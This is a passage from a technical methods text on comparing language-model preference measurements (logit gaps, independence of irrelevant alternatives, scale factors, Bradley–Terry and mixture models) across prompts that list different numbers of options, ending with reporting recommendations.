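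The ordinary language model gave the opposite result. On average, the paraphrase left its gap to the original wrong answer almost unchanged (−0.01 nats) and reduced its gap to both wordings together by 0.43 nats, which is nearer to Luce's prediction. But its gaps on individual questions changed much more than Jev's. Large changes in both directions can average to zero, so readers who see only the average may wrongly conclude that IIA holds.

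### A gap that grows with the list

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) shuffled the wrong answers to each question once, then added them one at a time, so each longer list contains the shorter ones. They tracked the gap between the right answer and the first wrong one as the list grew. Comparing existing tests doesn't isolate the option count like this. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and MMLU has four, but MMLU-Pro's questions are also harder.

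They tested Laya, an open model that, like Jev, returns a probability for each option in one pass. They used the released version and one they had trained further on questions about customer support. The gap grew with the number of options in both versions and on every set of questions, by 0.24 to 2.07 nats per doubling. They had predicted it would shrink in the released version.

These are raw gaps, which Laya divides by a temperature before it calculates probabilities. The further-trained version always divides by 5. The released version divides by 1.91 for two options and by 1.00 for six to ten. Dividing the average raw gaps by those temperatures gives the log-odds that a user would see:

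| Version and questions | Raw gap, 2 options | Raw gap, longest list | Log-odds, 2 options | Log-odds, longest list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, support topics (10 options) | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Released, staff requests (10 options) | 3.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Further trained, support topics (12 options) | 25.9 | 28.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Further trained, staff requests (12 options) | 16.7 | 22.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

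The largest slope, 2.07 raw nats per doubling, is therefore only about 0.41 nats in the probabilities. In the released version, the log-odds more than double, but most of that increase comes from the temperature change. With the temperature held at 1.91, the gap on support topics would have risen only from 2.8 to 3.1. The developers in effect built into the released model a scale factor that depends on the option count. To anyone comparing its probabilities across lists of different lengths without knowing this, preferences would seem to strengthen.

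Khan and colleagues also looked for a rule that predicts accuracy from the option count. If all the wrong options were equally strong competitors, the odds of a correct answer would be inversely proportional to their number, *K* − 1. The researchers let the exponent vary:

$$\ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}} = a - c\,\ln(K-1)$$

A *c* of 1 would mean that each new wrong option counted fully. The fitted values were between 0.68 and 0.88. With *c* at 0.75, eleven wrong options reduce the odds as much as six fully effective ones would. A *c* below 1 doesn't by itself contradict IIA, since some questions are easy whatever the wrong answers are, and some wrong answers are much weaker than others. With up to 24 options, the rule predicted accuracy to within about two points. With 35 options, on a list that mixed five sets of labels, it overestimated accuracy by up to about 15 points.

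### Which way the gap moves

Adding options changed the gaps in the experiments, but not always in the same direction. In Laya, the right answer's lead over its rival grew as the list got longer. In Jev, the right answer fell slightly behind its rival once the list had 16 or more options, at least when the added options were unrelated to the question.

The difference may come from the added options. Khan and colleagues mostly added labels from the same set, and Jev also favoured the right answer when the added option resembled the wrong answer, which then lost probability to the added option. But Khan and colleagues did not control how similar the added options were, so they don't claim that the same thing happened in Laya. The wrong answers compared with the right one also differed. Rajput and colleagues used the strongest wrong answer and chose questions on which Jev had no clear preference,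 while the wrong answer used for Laya was arbitrary and usually scored far below the right one.

Neither result predicts the direction of the change for a choice between a poem and a spreadsheet. Jev and Laya are dedicated decision models, and both experiments used questions with right answers, so a positive change means better separation of right answers from wrong ones. Preference questions have no right answer, so a positive change can't mean that. Buchanan and Foster did study preferences, but their index discards the sign of each change, and their lists had at most three options. Rajput and colleagues say that preference tasks remain to be tested.

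### Changes of ranking and changes of strength

A change in the gap reverses a choice only if it is larger than the gap and in the opposite direction. Suppose added options change gaps by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero. The chance that the leading option of a pair falls behind is then:

| Original gap | Changes with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats | Changes with a standard deviation of 1 nat |
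|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 25% | 42% |
| 0.5 nats | 5% | 31% |
| 1.5 nats | almost zero | 7% |

Jev's answers follow this pattern. Across all the banking questions, adding one option that wasn't a paraphrase changed the top answer 5% to 6% of the time, compared with 1% for an identical repeat. On the questions where Jev was undecided, the rate was 14% to 16%. Adding a paraphrase changed the top answer more often, on 15% of all the banking questions. In some of those cases, the paraphrase itself may have become the top answer, which wouldn't reverse the order of the original two options.

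Khan and colleagues tested ranking and strength separately by asking Laya about every pair. Let $g_j$ be the gap between an option and rival *j* when a prompt lists only those two. If IIA held, the option's probability in the full list would be

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j}}$$

For example, a poem that leads three other tasks by 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 nats in separate pairs should have a probability of 0.55 when one prompt lists all four. A simpler prediction is that an option that beats every rival in pairs will rank first in the full list.

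Pairwise results predicted Laya's accuracy on full lists of 12 or 24 options fairly well. The share of lists in which the right answer won all its pairs was within 4.7 percentage points of that accuracy. The pairwise results were less reliable for individual lists, correctly predicting in 78% to 94% of them whether Laya would choose the right answer. In 22% to 38% of Laya's errors on full lists, the right answer had won every pair.

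The probabilities calculated from the pairs predicted strength poorly, missing the actual ones by 9 to 23 points on average. On the staff requests, for instance, the further-trained version answered 86.0% of the 12-option questions correctly, close to the 82.8% predicted from the pairs, but the predicted probability of the right answer was off by 22 points. The texts were synthetic and another language model wrote the labels, so the exact figures may not carry over to other questions.

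This agrees with the portfolio results, where the models rarely produced cycles and always recognised a plainly better portfolio, yet a useless third option changed their log-odds. Changing the number of options is therefore more likely to alter the size of a gap than the ordering. The exception is options with nearly equal scores, which tend to be more numerous in a long list.

### Where the influence comes from

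Nobody in these studies traced the effect through a network's internal computations, but comparing systems narrows down the explanation. Kev-4B, another model that Rajput and colleagues tested, scores each option separately and then normalises the scores. Adding an option changed its gaps by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Normalising alone can't change the odds between two options, so the larger changes in Jev probably come from processing the options together. Laya's architecture allows this directly, because its final layers let each option's internal representation draw on the others.

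Two more tests on Jev support this account. Replacing the options' names with neutral ones such as "Option 37", and moving the original text into a description, did not reduce the effect, so it doesn't depend on the names alone. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same call changed the average probability of the right answer by less than 0.0006. Extra text in the call was therefore not enough to change the odds, though it might be for a language model that reads everything as one prompt.

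Processing options together could change a gap in at least two ways. The longer list might change the scale, making every gap larger or smaller by the same factor, or it might change how the model values particular options. If *g* is the old gap and *g′* the new one, then

$$g' = r\,g + s$$

where *r* is the change of scale and *s* is specific to the pair. With *r* = 1.2 and *s* = 0, a gap of 1.5 becomes 1.8 and a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.24, and no ranking changes. A nonzero *s* can reverse a choice. Both may have occurred in Jev. Unrelated and random options favoured the right answer only where it was already ahead, as a larger scale would produce, while an option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer in particular.

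Buchanan and Foster's table only weakly supports their suggestion that sensitivity to position is closely related to sensitivity to added options. They base it on the fact that models that failed one test often failed the other, but the correlation between the two indices is about 0.24 across the twelve models. For example, Gemma 2 9B was among the best at treating identical portfolios alike and among the worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the reverse.

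Training can make the gaps more stable. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen attitude to risk, they penalised any difference between the gap in a two-option prompt and the average gap over all six orders of a three-option one. Together with other changes to the training, this raised the index from 0.587 to 0.800 for one target and from 0.355 to 0.948 for the other. The original model's index was already 0.920, only slightly below 0.948, but the scale factor was about 26 times as large after training. An added portfolio now shifted the gap by the equivalent of about 0.1 points of return, compared with at least 4 before training. Reading the options together therefore doesn't have to make the gaps unstable, at least for three portfolios in a familiar format.

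### Asking about each option separately

Researchers who can't retrain a model can avoid the influence of the option list by not showing it to the model. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option and compared the probabilities of "yes". Adding other options, up to a total of 128, changed the log ratio of two options' probabilities by at most about 0.02 nats. Jev gave practically the same results whether the questions were sent in one call or separately.

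Asking Jev about each option separately and taking the one with the highest probability of "yes" was right 8.7 percentage points less often than asking it to choose from the list. With 128 options, the separate questions were right 69.3% of the time and the list 84.9%. Ties explain little of this difference, since only 3.9% of calls had a tie for the highest probability. Kev-4B had a similar weakness. On the contested questions, its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two options to 57.8% with 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%.

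The loss varies by task. In the picture experiment described earlier, judging three statements separately was almost as accurate as choosing among them. Preferences can't be scored for accuracy, but the results from Jev show that asking about each option separately can produce a different top option than asking for a direct choice. A stable score from separate questions may therefore not reflect what the model would choose from the list.

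### Rating scales of different lengths

The points on a rating scale are options too, but they overlap in meaning, so it would be strange to expect IIA to hold for them. Suppose a model asked about the importance of religion gives "very important" 0.60, "rather important" 0.30, "not very important" 0.08 and "not at all important" 0.02. If the researcher drops the last answer, IIA implies that the others share its 2% in proportion to their probabilities, giving 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08. Someone who understood the scale would move the 2% to the nearest remaining answer, giving 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The gap between the first and third answers would fall from 2.01 to 1.79 nats, even though the underlying opinion is the same.

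Models also have trouble using long scales. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, to Google's LaMDA and PaLM models in 2022. With ten-point scales, the probabilities were noisy and unstable and failed basic validity checks, so she collapsed those scales into two categories, positive and negative. She rejected three or four categories because they needed arbitrary boundaries and new wordings.

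New wordings are a problem because the models were biased towards some of them. They gave more probability to "somewhat important" than to "moderately important", and too little to "rather important" whatever the question. They were also biased towards positive answers such as "very important". Scales of different lengths differ in wording as well as in number of points, and either could change the result.

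To correct for the models' bias toward certain answers, Johnson estimated how much probability each answer received without a real question, then replaced that baseline with one from the human survey data. This roughly halved PaLM's probability for "very important" on the question about religion. Because the correction uses human answers, a closer match with people afterwards is weaker evidence that the model shares their views.

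The difficulty with long scales may persist in models newer than LaMDA and PaLM. According to Khan and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues asked the same questions on scales of 2 to 14 points, and every model tested made less use of the available scale as the number of points grew. A model that keeps to a few points on a long scale could appear to hold a firmer opinion than it does on a short one.

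## Comparing preferences across prompts with different option counts

Adding options to a prompt can change both the logit gap between two tasks and the scale of all the gaps, so how a researcher compares readings from a two-option prompt with those from a prompt with more options depends on the research question.

The sign of the gap between two tasks is enough to show which one the model ranks higher. If the poem scores higher than the spreadsheet in both prompts after rotation, the model ranks them in the same order in both. A change of scale can't reverse the sign, and the shifts described in the last section reversed the order mostly when the two options were already close.

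To measure the strength of the preference, the researcher needs the corrected gap between the same two tasks in each prompt. If the gap is 1.5 nats with two options and 1.0 with five, the poem's share of sampled answers that name either task falls from 82% to 73%. That is a real difference in behavior, but it is harder to tell whether the utilities have moved closer together, because the scale factor may have fallen instead.

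How far a favourite option stands out depends partly on the other options. A comparison between prompts with different numbers of options is fair if the researcher names the favourite in advance, draws the other options for both prompts at random from the same pool, and measures the favourite's logit against the mean logit of the others.

### What existing prompts allow

Researchers often want to compare prompts that someone else has already run. What they can conclude depends on how many options the prompts share. To see why, take the equation from Buchanan and Foster but let the scale differ between prompts:

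$$z_i(x) = \kappa(x)\,V_i + \zeta(x)$$

Assume that rotation has removed the label and position bias, and that each option has the same utility $V_i$ in both prompts.

**No shared option.** One prompt lists the poem and the spreadsheet, and the other lists an essay and a translation. Add any number *t* to the utilities of the essay and the translation, and subtract $\kappa t$ from the second prompt's constant. The logits stay exactly the same:

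$$\kappa\,(V_i + t) + (\zeta - \kappa t) = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

The data therefore fit equally well whether the model values the essay and the translation far above the poem or far below the spreadsheet. More readings of the same two prompts won't show which is true. Comparing the raw logits assumes that the two prompts have the same constant.

If utility depends on measurable features of the options, those features can link prompts that have no option in common. Buchanan and Foster's 170 portfolios could form 14,365 pairs, but they estimated each open model's attitude to risk from only 680, chosen to separate the effects of return and risk as clearly as possible. Their formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the corrected gaps, so it could reasonably predict the gap between two portfolios that never appeared together, but there is no such formula for poems and spreadsheets.

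When two prompts share only one option, even the order of two other options, one from each prompt, can depend on an assumption about scale. Suppose the poem leads the spreadsheet by 1.5 nats in a two-option prompt and leads the essay by 2.0 nats in a five-option prompt. Setting the poem's utility to zero in both prompts fixes the shift between them. If the scales are equal, the spreadsheet is 0.5 nats ahead of the essay. But if one nat in the five-option prompt corresponds to half a nat in the two-option prompt, the poem leads the essay by only 1.0 nat on the two-option scale, which puts the essay 0.5 nats ahead of the spreadsheet.

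Two options from different prompts can be ordered reliably when an option that appears in both prompts ranks between them. If the essay ranks above the poem in one prompt and the poem ranks above the spreadsheet in the other, the essay ranks above the spreadsheet regardless of how each prompt's logits are scaled.

**Two shared options.** Now suppose the five-option prompt also lists the spreadsheet, and the poem leads it there by 1.0 nat. If the prompts differ only in scale, the same difference in utility produced 1.5 nats in one and 1.0 in the other. One nat in the longer prompt is therefore worth 1.5 in the shorter one, and the poem's lead over the essay becomes

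$$2.0 \times \frac{1.5}{1.0} = 3.0$$

on the two-option scale. We could then compare the essay with tasks that appeared only in two-option prompts, as long as those prompts all have the same scale.

The assumption that the prompts differ only in scale is strong. The poem's lead over the spreadsheet might have fallen because a similar task on the longer list took probability from the poem. In that case the scale would be unchanged, and multiplying by 1.5 would be a mistake. With only two shared options, there is one gap per prompt, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

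A third shared option lets us test whether the prompts differ only in scale. Suppose the poem leads the translation by 0.9 nats in a two-option prompt. If only the scale differs, it should lead by 0.6 nats in the five-option prompt. A lead near 0.6 supports the conversion, while a lead still at 0.9 counts against it.

The shared options also need to be far enough apart for the conversion to be precise. If each of the three gaps in the conversion has an independent standard error of 0.2 nats, the converted gap of 3.0 has a standard error of about 0.8. If the poem had led the spreadsheet by only 0.3 and 0.2 nats in the two prompts, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the standard error would be larger than the converted gap.

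Ratios of gaps need no conversion, since the poem's lead over the essay is twice its lead over the spreadsheet on either scale. Economists rely on ratios for this reason, as *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) explains. It simulated choices by people who consider only some of the available options, and used their past choices to guess which ones. When the options' attributes stayed fixed, an incomplete guess could change the estimated scale, but the trade-offs between attributes were still recoverable. When the attributes varied from choice to choice, the trade-offs were harder to recover.

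### Designs for new data

A researcher who is still planning the prompts can build in the links. These are the main designs, with the number of prompts each needs for ten tasks:

| Design | What stays fixed | Prompts for ten tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Two options in every prompt | 90 (45 pairs in both orders) | Doesn't test long lists |
| Blocks of four | Four options in every prompt | 60 (15 blocks, four rotations each) | A gap can depend on the other tasks in the block |
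| Reference option in every prompt | One task that all the others face | 18 (nine pairs in both orders) | An unusual reference distorts every comparison |
| Nested option sets | The tasks under study, while the list grows | 54 (one sequence from two options to ten, with rotation) | The result depends on which tasks join, and when |
| One yes-or-no question per task | The question and its two answers | 10 | Measures willingness, not choice |

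The usual way to rank tasks is to compare every pair. The number of prompts grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks, so 50 tasks need 2,450 prompts. Every prompt has two options, which removes one source of error, but the results may not apply to longer lists. When Khan and colleagues predicted a decision model's answers on full lists from its answers to pairs, they came close to its actual accuracy but not to its actual probabilities.

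Blocks of a constant size are a compromise. With ten tasks, 15 blocks of four can be arranged so each task appears in six blocks and meets every other task exactly twice. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. Rotating the order of the options in every block takes 60 prompts, compared with 90 for showing every pair in both orders, and each prompt is closer to the kind of list a deployed model might face. However, the gaps describe choices among four options, so researchers need to convert them before comparing them with gaps from pairs.

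A shared reference option is the easiest way to link many prompts, including prompts with different numbers of options. If the model almost never picks the reference task, its probability will be too low to measure on a company's model that returns only a few token probabilities. If the reference task resembles another option, it may take probability mainly from that option. Two references with clearly different utilities are better than one, because comparing the gap between them across prompts also shows whether the scale has changed.

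Nested option sets are the only design in the table that directly measures the effect of list length. The researcher starts with the poem and the spreadsheet, adds an essay, then a translation, and so on, and records the gap between the original two at every length. Khan and colleagues used up to ten random draws per question so that their results didn't depend on a single sequence, and a preference study needs several sequences for the same reason. The study can use fewer prompts by skipping lengths, since lists of two, four and eight take 14 prompts per sequence.

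Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option avoids the influence of the list, but Rajput and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy for Jev. A model's general tendency to say yes cancels out when we compare two tasks. This design works best for questions about willingness, such as which tasks a model would agree to do at all.

### Turning pairs into scores

All-pairs data contain more gaps than tasks, so researchers usually summarise them with one score per task. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model:

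$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the score of task *i*. This is the softmax for two options, so the difference between two scores is a predicted logit gap in nats. Only differences matter, and researchers often make the scores add up to zero.

With counts of written answers, a program searches for the scores that make the observed wins most likely. This works only if no group of tasks wins every comparison with the rest, because otherwise the gap between the groups' scores could grow without limit. With logits, every gap is finite, so we only need a chain of compared pairs that connects all the tasks.

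Logits also make the calculation simpler. If $g_{ij}$ is the corrected gap between tasks *i* and *j*, and the study covers all pairs of *n* tasks, the scores with the smallest squared errors are

$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij}$$

Suppose the poem leads the spreadsheet by 1.5 nats, the spreadsheet leads the essay by 0.5, and the poem leads the essay by 2.3. The scores are 1.27, −0.33 and −0.93, which imply gaps of 1.6, 0.6 and 2.2. Each gap is off by 0.1 because the measured gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 2.0, not 2.3. With ten tasks there are 45 gaps and only nine free scores, so the errors are a thorough check on whether one scale fits all the choices.

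Using all the pairs also reduces random error. If one corrected gap has an error of *σ*, the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores has an error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.45*σ* for ten tasks. With a single reference task, the gap between two other tasks has an error of 1.41*σ* because it is the difference of two readings. Running the reference design with five different wordings would reduce this to 0.63*σ*, but would take 90 prompts, as many as using all the pairs. These figures assume independent errors, so they don't include the error from a wording that favours the same task in every pair.

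Another check is to hold back some pairs and predict which option wins in each, as Zhou and Ackerman did before using their rankings. This tests only whether the predicted winners are correct, so a ranking can pass even if its predicted probabilities are systematically wrong.

### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one set of scores is enough to predict a model's preferences. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, labelling the options with randomly chosen letters. This gave 9,800 prompts per model and task, and they sampled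 each prompt repeatedly.

If all choices come from one set of scores plus independent noise, the win rates constrain one another. For example, if the poem beats the spreadsheet 70% of the time and the spreadsheet beats the essay 80% of the time, the poem must beat the essay at least 80% of the time. The researchers measured the average shortfall from this rule over all sets of three items and compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated data sets, where the chance of winning depended only on the difference between two items' overall win rates.

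The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones, even when the researchers fixed the wording and the order. The difference was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations and about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas. In one example, GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent noise can explain the results. Their simulation is slightly less general than this conclusion, because it uses overall win rates in place of the unknown scores.

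They propose that a model holds several consistent orderings and draws on a different one from one answer to the next. Three orderings are enough to produce a cycle:

| Ordering, each used a third of the time | Poem or spreadsheet | Spreadsheet or essay | Essay or poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, spreadsheet, essay | Poem | Spreadsheet | Poem |
| Spreadsheet, essay, poem | Spreadsheet | Spreadsheet | Essay |
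| Essay, poem, spreadsheet | Poem | Essay | Essay |

The model chooses the poem over the spreadsheet, the spreadsheet over the essay, and the essay over the poem, each two thirds of the time. Each pair has a logit gap of 0.69 nats, yet a Bradley–Terry fit would give all three tasks the same score. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in voting in 1785.

To look for such orderings, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

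$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

Ordering *k* applies with probability $\pi_k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model then picks at random. This mixture of orderings was fitted to four fifths of the pairs and used to predict the rest. In most combinations of model and task, it predicted at least as well as a single ordering, with or without the random picks. It improved predictions most on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

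Finding more than one ordering doesn't necessarily mean a model has more than one set of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver. The mixture also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. It found only one ordering in eight of the 28 combinations, including Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, even though Gemma's choices there also failed the test for a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like several orderings and that they have no independent evidence for the ones they found. In their tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable at five.

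If the account is right, list length could change a gap in another way. Suppose the poem leads the spreadsheet by 2 nats in one ordering and trails it by 2 in another. If the orderings have weights of 70% and 30%, the poem wins 65% of the time, which is a gap of 0.63 nats. If the weights are equal, the gap is zero. A longer list might shift the weights without changing either ordering. The study used only pairs, so it doesn't test this.

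### Giving each prompt its own scale

Economists face the same scale problem when they compare choice data from different surveys. In a survey, a smaller scale means that people's choices depend less on the measured features and more on chance. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out a test for this in 1993. The researcher first fits each data set separately, then fits both together with the same utilities, but lets all the gaps between utilities in one data set be multiplied by a common factor. If the joint fit is much worse, the data sets differ in more than scale. If it isn't, the researcher can then test whether the factor differs from 1.

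The order of these steps matters because a single factor has no clear meaning if the utilities themselves differ, and a test of whether it equals 1 could then be misleading in either direction.

For two prompts that share *m* options, the separate fits use 2(*m* − 1) gaps. The joint fit uses *m* − 1 gaps and one factor, which leaves *m* − 2 checks. There are therefore no checks with two shared options and one with three, which matches the argument above. With logits, much of the comparison can be done on a chart that plots each shared option's gap to the spreadsheet in the long prompt against the same gap in the short prompt. If only the scale differs, the points lie near a straight line through the origin whose slope is the ratio of the scales.

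A study with several option counts can model the scale as a function of the option count. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, did this for a survey about travel times and costs. They varied the number of alternatives, attributes, attribute levels and choices per person, as well as the range of the levels. All five affected how random people's choices were. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, built a similar model in which the scale depended on the number of alternatives and choice sets.

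Fitting such a function requires measurements at three or more option counts, because different curves can fit two points exactly and differ elsewhere. For example, a gap might fall from 1.5 nats with two options to 1.0 with five. If the scale shrinks by a constant percentage for each added option, the predicted gap with ten options is 0.51 nats. If it shrinks by a constant percentage each time the number of options doubles, the predicted gap is 0.74 nats.

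In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt use two surveys to show how easily the results can mislead. A model with several scales has to fix one of them at an arbitrary value, and the reported preferences change with that decision. In the example above, the poem's lead over the essay is 3.0 if we fix the two-option prompt's scale at 1, and 2.0 if we fix the other prompt's scale at 1 instead. Both figures are correct, but a reader who found 3.0 in one paper and 2.0 in another would wrongly conclude that the preferences differ. Davis and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that separating scale from preference may remain difficult even in models that include both.

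### A model for questions with 2 to 10 options

Test designers have a related method, the nominal response model, which R. Darrell Bock published in 1972. It estimates how attractive each answer is, including the wrong ones, to people of different ability. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, adapted it to language models. They recorded the probabilities that 189 models gave to the answer labels on 31,554 questions with between 2 and 10 options. The main part of their formula for a logit is

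$$u_{jik} = s_j\,(a_{ik}\,\theta_j + c_{ik} + \delta_{jk})$$

The indices *j*, *i* and *k* stand for the model, the question and the option. The model's ability is $\theta_j$. An option's basic appeal is $c_{ik}$, and $a_{ik}$ is how much that appeal changes with ability. The model's bias towards a position in the list is $\delta_{jk}$, and its sharpness, $s_j$, multiplies all its gaps between options. A further term accounts for models giving habitual answers when a question is too hard for them.

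On held-out results, the formula predicted a model's top answer 70.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the better of two versions of Bock's original. Without the sharpness term, it was right 70.4% of the time, so differences in sharpness between models explained only a little of what the other terms missed.

A preference study can't use the option scores $c_{ik}$ to compare prompts with different numbers of options. Adding the same constant to every option's score in a question doesn't change the probabilities, so Fei and colleagues make the scores sum to zero within each question. Each score is therefore relative to the average for its question, and the top option's score rises with the number of options even if its lead over every other option stays the same. The questions share only the models that answered them, so the method can compare the models' abilities across questions but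 not the options.

The formula also keeps each model's sharpness fixed across list lengths. If longer lists shrank every model's gaps by the same factor, $a_{ik}$ and $c_{ik}$ could account for most of the change, but the formula has no term for shrinkage that affects only some models. A version for preferences could give each model a separate sharpness for every option count, but estimating these values would require presenting the same options in lists of several lengths. This version would also have to remove or change the fallback term, because that term depends on which answer is correct.

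### What to report

Readers can check a comparison between prompts of different lengths only if the paper gives enough detail. At a minimum it should include:

- the full text of each prompt, with every option and label, and the rule for adding options to the longer lists;
- the quantity compared, such as a logit gap or a renormalised probability, and the tokens counted for each label;
- the probability outside the options, separately for each option count;
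- the number of rotations and random starting orders, with the gaps before and after correction;
- the options that the prompts share and the gaps between them in each prompt;
- whether the analysis assumes equal scales or estimates their ratio, and the standard error of that ratio;
- how well one set of scores fits, including its errors on held-out pairs;
- for a claim about a favourite, how the researchers picked it and where its rivals came from.

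Suppose the logit for writing the poem is 21 when the model has two tasks to choose from and 17 when it has ten. The two logits include different constants, so they don't support the claim that the model wants to write the poem more when it has two options.

With suitable measurements, the paper could instead report: "The model preferred the poem to the spreadsheet at both list lengths. After we corrected for order, the poem led by 1.5 nats with two options and 1.1 with ten. Its lead over the essay fell in about the same proportion, from 2.4 to 1.8 nats. This suggests that gaps were generally smaller in the longer list, and we found no sign of a change specific to the poem."
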